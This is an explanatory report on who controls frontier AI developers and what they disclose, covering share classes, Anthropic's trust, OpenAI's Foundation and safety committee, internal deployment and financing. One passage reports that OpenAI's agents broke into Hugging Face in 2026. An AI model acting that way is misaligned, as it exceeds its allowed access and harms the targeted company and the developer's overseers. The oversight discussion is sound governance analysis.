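# Can AI developers be trusted to disclose their plans and who controls them?

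## What would it mean to disclose plans and controllers?

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI's running survey of the industry, attributes the world's most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". Outsiders rely mainly on these organisations' own blog posts, interviews, company filings and reports to regulators to learn what they intend, who runs them and what their unreleased models can do. The law requires some of these disclosures, but even then the company usually chooses the wording.

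Whether outsiders can trust AI developers depends on the answers to three questions. Are the people in charge open about their goals? What would outsiders need in order to check? How could anyone catch one person or a small group inside a developer using its models for private ends? The answers depend on what "control" and "plans" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

The main developers are these:

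- OpenAI, of San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and began in 2015 as a nonprofit.
- Anthropic, also of San Francisco, makes the Claude models; former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops AI models alongside its social networks.
- SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, makes the Grok models.
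- China has several developers near the frontier, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI counts six leading Chinese firms, which together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Four meanings of control

Controlling a company can mean owning it, holding its voting rights, choosing its directors or running its daily work. One person may do all of these in a small family firm, but different people do them at the leading AI companies. An accurate statement about who owns a developer can therefore mislead readers about who runs it.

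Ownership means equity, a claim on a share of the company's value, which need not bring any say in what the company does. For instance, Amazon and Google own a class of Anthropic stock with no voting rights except where the law requires them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Voting control means having enough votes to decide matters put to shareholders, such as a merger or the election of directors. Where every share carries one vote, voting control follows ownership. Many companies now separate the two by issuing several classes of stock. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did so, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic is an extreme case, since its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote and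 no claim on profits. In its filing, the company warns buyers of its ordinary stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Directors hire the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approve the largest decisions. Shareholders normally elect directors, but a company's charter can give that power to someone else. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, the power belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that sits above the for-profit company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation received 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation nevertheless appoints every director and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that scrutinised the reorganisation,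 adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors but others can also dismiss them, which OpenAI's summary omits.

Directing the daily work means deciding which models to train, on which computers and with what instructions. Shareholder registers and lists of directors don't show who does this. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff inside a developer can sometimes rewrite a model's standing instructions or change which tools it can reach, and that an employee with the right permissions could steer it toward harmful goals. That employee might own no stock and hold no votes. For this reason, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to report roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior they are. Developers have no standard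 procedure for reporting on those models, so an outsider can often learn who elects a company's board without learning who could instruct its strongest model.

### Three meanings of plans

The most general kind of plan is a mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tied their missions to their legal form by becoming public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a balance between stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the specific purpose of "responsible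 development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The duty is to balance these interests, and it does not rank them. The public cannot enforce it, because under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance. A company can also change the wording of its mission. Willison (2026), a programmer who compared Anthropic's successive corporate documents, found that the 2021 version contained the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and that later versions replaced this with the long-term benefit of humanity. Both versions are compatible with almost anything an AI company might do next year. A mission is therefore weak evidence about plans, even when the people who wrote it are sincere.

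A working target commits a company to much more. Kwon and Casper record that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly set two dated goals: AI that can do the work of a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these dates, which no law required, because they give outsiders something to check. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the company has achieved its goals, since there is no agreed test for an automated researcher and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has built one.

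Anthropic has disclosed a similar ambition in its share-sale filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, which then helps to build its own successor. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That is a far more informative statement of intent than the company's public purpose, though it does not contradict that purpose.

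The most specific kind of plan is a decision about a particular model: whether to train it, let staff use it, release it or hold it back. Disclosing such a decision is much less useful after the company has carried it out, because outsiders can no longer object in time. Charnock and colleagues give an example of relatively early disclosure. Before releasing its Claude Mythos model, Anthropic published test results, including a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also revealed that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model for dangerous behaviour before letting staff use it widely. OpenAI has disclosed that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop a release. To know how the committee uses that power, outsiders would need a record of its decisions on actual models.

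### Who receives a disclosure

A developer can tell one audience something that it keeps from another, often for good reasons. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed an early scheme for deciding who should learn what. Governments would receive descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including the data, computing power and training methods. Rival developers and independent experts would receive only safety information: test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information sometimes overlap, because a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable. They add that a government office needs secure storage, technical competence, the legal authority to act and enough independence to act impartially if it is to make good use of even a full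 disclosure.

The public usually gets its fullest account of a private company from its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, with legal liability for material errors and omissions. In the United States, it is the main part of the Form S-1 registration statement that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The liability gives a prospectus more weight than a blog post, but no official vouches for its truth. The front page of Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June, long before the public saw the document. A company also writes a prospectus for investors, who mostly want to know what might change the value of their shares. Mowshowitz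 complains that Anthropic's discusses the danger of AI to human survival briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company.

Regulators can demand information that the public never sees, but what they receive may contain little detail. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of risk, but Kwon and Casper note that it doesn't require them to send the underlying test data.

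An independent assessor is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, records or practices and reports its own findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot settle whether a developer deserves trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. It proposes that assessors give their full findings to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give everyone else a summary. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did this kind of work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

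In August 2026, Anthropic gave the public less information in its risk report than it gave METR, which read a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was of it.

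METR published its own conclusions in November. AP (2026) reported the main one, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of the reasoning stayed private because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it did so. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Members of the public can weigh METR's judgement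 against Anthropic's, but they cannot repeat the work.

Litigation can also force disclosure. A judge can order a company to hand over private messages that people did not expect outsiders to read, and can make its executives answer questions under oath. But a court hears only about the dispute someone has brought, often years after the events.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. Kwon and Casper define it more narrowly, as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Charnock and colleagues object that this definition leaves out models that are sold to customers but also write training code or run safety tests for their developer. They define it by the task instead, and include any model whose work materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure.

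Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors scrutinize a model once a company releases it, but they can't do this with a model that only employees can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies tell the public about the capabilities of released systems at or shortly after release, but that it is unclear whether they assess internal systems in the same way. The internal systems may also be more powerful. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request and keep for their own research, and internal systems that can launch training runs or alter experimental code. They contrast these systems with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug development, where companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

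Developers also use their internal models to help build later commercial ones. Staff at Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. If AI speeds up research, a constant delay between building a model and announcing it conceals more and more progress. Suppose a developer releases its models six months after it first uses them. If its research doubled in pace, it would make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in a year, and the public would be further behind even though the company had become no more secretive.

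Outsiders who rely on models they can download and examine are even further behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these models trail the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, not counting anything the companies haven't yet announced. Because internal models can change continuously, without a launch to prompt an announcement, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on them every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly.

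## Who controls the leading American companies, on paper and in practice?

Anyone can look up who holds the votes at the leading American AI companies. At SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent), founders hold most of the shareholder votes, so they can choose the directors. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the general vote, but a separate trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints every director. It is much harder to learn how the trust and the nonprofit use their powers, and whether either would overrule management when a lot of money was at stake.

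### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It has five classes of stock, described on the front page of its registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few limited matters | No |
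| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors, with no general vote | No |

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total vote, or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote, so Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. According to Lichtenberg, the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their combined vote is somewhat above 50.1%.

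Their financial stakes are much smaller. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company before the sale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. They can give away nearly all of their stock and keep control, whereas at most companies with super-voting shares (shares that carry more votes each than those sold to the public), a founder who gives away stock eventually gives up control. The founders earn nothing from the Class F share, which removes one motive for abusing it, but they could end up controlling a company in which they had little money at stake.

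The seven founders who share control of Anthropic are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that the list omits Mann, whom Anthropic had called a co-founder less than two weeks before it filed. Mann has been at the company since it began in January 2021, but according to a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus, he will have no part in deciding how the Class F share votes. Dina also reports that the seven can name ranked successors confidentially, so the public may not know who is next in line.

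The founders vote the Class F share as a block if most of them agree. Lichtenberg explains that if they don't, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal while the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass by the same margin as if the Class F share did not exist. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore leave the decision to ordinary shareholders, who include the founders themselves.

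The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer could replace only some of the directors each year. Most large American companies now elect all their directors annually. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only after enough of them have left.

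### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because they did not want shareholders alone to choose the board. The lawyers who designed it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, and wanted experts in AI and ethics to gain, over time, the right to elect a majority of the directors. Cory Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, writes that the trustees have no shares but receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

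Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus, the general shareholder vote fills three of them, and the founders in effect control that vote. The trust elects the other four. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

Anthropic keeps some influence over the trust. Before appointing a trustee, the existing trustees must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The notice requirement is much weaker than a veto, but it lets a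 founder object before an appointment is made.

The trust also needs an additional approval to fill one of its four board seats, so it can fill three of the seven seats on its own authority, the same number as the founders. If directors voted according to who had elected them, the seat that needs the additional approval would decide the outcome.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The employees' votes come from the Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Staff could therefore help the founders defeat a trust that had strayed from its purpose, or withhold their support from founders who wanted to get rid of a trust that was doing its job. But employees also depend on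 the founders for their jobs, and many presumably have a lot of money in the company's stock.

Outsiders complained for years that they could not tell how strong the trust was. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. Three weeks before the prospectus came out, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found no way in the company's charter for shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. A voting agreement that might have bound the trust to choose directors in a particular way was also secret. The prospectus was a large improvement because it disclosed who holds the deciding vote, what happens in a deadlock and when the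 founders' power ends. Anthropic could have published much of this earlier, when it was already asking the public to take comfort from the trust.

Until shortly before the share sale, the trust was not using its full power to elect directors. It had held the right to elect four, a majority of the board, since February 2026. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust went about five months without the majority it was entitled to.

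The trust has mostly chosen directors with experience in business and government. In October they were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the expertise the trust is meant to have, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough to catch a dishonest executive, but it is less reassuring if the trustees have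 to judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous, because they would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

It isn't clear that Anthropic's trustees would have a say in whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a decision. The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, which is a slow way to influence a decision about one model. Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first ones.

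### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, has a simpler structure. The Class A shares it sells to the public carry one vote each, while the Class B shares held by Musk and a few other insiders carry ten. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported in May that this gave Musk 85.1% of the votes.

The effect of ten-vote shares is easy to calculate. If they make up a fraction *b* of all the shares, their fraction of the votes is

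10*b* ÷ (10*b* + (1 − *b*)), which simplifies to 10*b* ÷ (1 + 9*b*).

If one person owns only ten-vote shares and everyone else owns only one-vote shares, that person needs just over one eleventh of the stock (9.1%) for a majority of the votes. With 20% of the stock, they would have 71% of the votes. By the same arithmetic, Musk would need at least about 36% of SpaceX's stock to hold his 85.1% of the votes. His actual stake must be larger, because other insiders also hold ten-vote shares.

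Selling shares to the public hardly weakens this kind of control. SpaceX hoped to raise $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, a Reuters report carried by RTÉ and based on excerpts from the draft prospectus. At that valuation, the new shares would make up about 4% of the company. If Musk started with 36% of the stock and 85.1% of the votes, he would still have about 84% of the votes after the sale.

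Musk is also SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of its nine-member board. The draft prospectus contained terms that could limit shareholders' influence over board elections and send certain legal claims to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so the public could also learn less from lawsuits. It is clear that Musk controls SpaceX, but a shareholder who thought he was taking reckless risks with AI could do little except sell.

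Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has more than 50% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg. Like Meta, Alphabet has shares that carry ten votes each, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of them. In 2025 these shares gave the two men a combined majority of the votes, although neither was chief executive. Alphabet also sells a class of shares with no votes.

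Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Alphabet's shareholders elect the directors who oversee that mission, and no outside trust or nonprofit appoints any of them. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are therefore fairly transparent about who has power but offer little protection if those people misuse it.

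### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI gives its strongest formal powers to a nonprofit, but its first reorganisation proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After more than a year of reviews, both states agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

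The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detail. The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's directors comes from a special class of stock called Class N, a name Anthropic uses for shares with no general vote. While the Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its main assets, or, with limited exceptions, to create new shares that can vote on directors.

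The Foundation's own board could decide to give up this power. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or any large reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and bill the Foundation. The agreement doesn't give him a veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop a change he opposed.

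On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

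Under these provisions, OpenAI's committee can itself stop a model's release. This is a more direct power over individual models than any Anthropic has disclosed for its trust, whose trustees can elect directors who might stop a release.

OpenAI also promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, that a second Foundation director would stay off the company's board, and that it would publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first.

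The text has weak points. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. Bonta's office also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the information it had supplied was accurate, so even the state's agreement depended partly on what the company chose to disclose.

### How OpenAI's safeguards have worked

The Foundation can control the company only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. The agreement requires those nine to take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide that training.

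On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline, OpenAI appointed a second director who would serve only the Foundation. It chose Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed it to calm an uproar over its safety record. The timing does look convenient, but OpenAI kept its promise and could easily have chosen someone less likely to ask difficult questions.

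Some OpenAI directors have financial ties to companies that do business with it. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* uses documents from *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, to list larger conflicts. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes. Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, is also chief executive of Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision for personal gain, but they mean that several of the people who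 are supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission could profit from its commercial growth in ways that a list of directors doesn't reveal.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the nonprofit better than earlier proposals, which would have left it mainly handing out grants. She worries about the shared directors because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said it is hard to know how well the company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

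Fried, quoted in Fortune (2026), makes a different criticism. The Foundation's legal powers are real, and he argues that its directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", when the board dismissed Altman. He doesn't expect the present directors, whom Altman selected according to Fortune, to do anything drastic soon, but he worries that the arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may be less congenial. Both criticisms could be right, since a board of Altman's allies might be too timid today and a different board could use the same powers dangerously later.

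The best evidence of what the committee does in practice is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee had caused delays by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

His testimony shows that the committee has power in practice as well as on paper. Because he gave it under oath, it carries more weight than a company blog post. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that mattered little to the company. The testimony does not show what would happen if the committee tried to block a major release that Altman badly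 wanted.

The committee also has to find out about a danger before it can act. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides. The committee can then intervene, but its members are part-time board members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired several people for its grant-making. The Foundation had no chief executive either. OpenAI may have given the committee help that it hasn't announced. If so, it could easily answer this criticism by publishing the number of staff.

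Outsiders do not know exactly what the committee has the right to approve. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, and it had not released the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority when Not For Private Gain asked for it in September. This lack of information mattered in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks, but the public could not tell whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation, which is a reasonable role but does not replace hearing about the problem in time.

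In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has tested these claims yet. Bonta, who had accepted the Foundation as OpenAI's overseer a year earlier, was now treating it as partly responsible for the company's conduct.

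OpenAI's first mission report could answer some of these questions. The agreement requires "fully public reports at least annually" but sets no exact date. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the anniversary of the reorganisation, which closed in late October 2025. By early December 2026, the report had attracted no obvious press coverage, so OpenAI may be late or may have published it quietly. The report must demonstrate progress toward the mission, but the agreement doesn't specify any other content or require an independent check, so OpenAI could comply by publishing a promotional account of its achievements.

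Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to describe when and how the committee delayed models, what staff and money the committee has, when it learned of security incidents, and how directors handle their conflicting duties. It has also asked whether the Foundation's powers would survive a sale of shares to the public. OpenAI submitted preliminary paperwork for such a sale in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Under the California agreement, OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's approval to let new shareholders vote on directors, and the state would get notice of any large reduction in the Foundation's rights. The nine shared directors would therefore have a large say in whether the nonprofit kept its control when investors were eager to buy.

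### Does the structure matter?

The details of share classes and committees may not matter much if companies with very different structures behave in the same way. Lévesque (2026) reaches roughly this conclusion in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She compares Alphabet, a traditional corporation, with OpenAI, which has moved from a nonprofit to a capped-profit hybrid to a public benefit corporation, and with Anthropic, which combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three claim to serve humanity, but in her judgement "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. She attributes this mainly to the cost of developing AI, which is so high that none of them can neglect investors.

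Anthropic says its structure protects it from this pressure. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, whom the prospectus describes as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", or elect a majority of the board. This is a good defence against an activist investor who demands higher profits, but it does less to relieve the pressure to pay the company's bills. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, at roughly $900 billion. Even if the founders ignore their shareholders, they still have to find that money, which will be hard if they fall far behind their competitors.

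OpenAI can point to the rule that its directors must disregard profit when they decide on safety, and to the delays that Kolter described. It also paused some of its training and testing in the summer of 2026, when a new model called Astra approached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. These examples count against the strongest version of Lévesque's claim, because the company accepted delays that cost money. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and nothing public shows that the committee, rather than management, ordered the pause. A traditional corporation might also have paused, to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment.

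The effects of structure are hard to separate from everything else because there are only three companies, all competing for the same customers and computing power. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a trust or committee stopped management from doing something profitable. Kolter's two requests may have been such cases. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing which models the committee delayed, why, and what management had planned to do with them.

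## Who finances the developers, and can the money be traced?

Frontier AI developers need so much money for computing power that even an investor with no voting rights can influence them. A supplier can set conditions on chips, a lender can tie a loan to sales targets, and a shareholder can decline to join the next funding round. Anthropic's share sale made many of these terms public. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know much less about what its investors can demand.

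### Influence without votes

Investors' conditions helped push OpenAI into its 2025 reorganisation. That March, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but it could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This gave OpenAI's directors a powerful reason to change the company's legal form, whether or not SoftBank had a vote.

Microsoft had even more leverage because it supplied both money and computing power, and its partnership with OpenAI gave it rights that a list of shareholders would not show. According to Fortune, the 2019 partnership restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital until October 2025, when Microsoft lifted the restriction after nearly a year of negotiation. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing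 from Microsoft. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any artificial general intelligence, until 2032.

Microsoft had already shown its influence in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

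Anthropic buys computing power from several companies, so none has an exclusive hold over it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and offer competing ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It owes this money whether or not it uses the computers, so it would still have to pay if it decided to slow down for safety reasons. It can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

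Its contracts with SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, create the opposite risk. They provide for up to $120.5 billion of spending into 2029, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk could therefore take away a large amount of a rival's computing power within about three months, although his company would lose about $3 billion a month in revenue.

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money that depends on its performance. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion on top of an initial purchase of shares, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. In April, Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts are public but that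 Anthropic blacked out the targets. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly Anthropic must grow to keep Google from deferring money.

An investor can also gain influence simply because a company hopes it will invest more. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He acknowledged that the implicit promise of money in later rounds could give such investors soft power. He was unusually frank about the problem, but the public saw the memo only because someone leaked it.

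Anthropic is now less vulnerable to this pressure. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. The total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026, but just over a quarter of its roughly $900 billion in total commitments. Zinner also cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights is not evidence that suppliers have used them to pressure the company.

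### The main outside investors

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026 and valued it at $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised most of the money. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake would fall from 27% to about 23% once all the money arrived.

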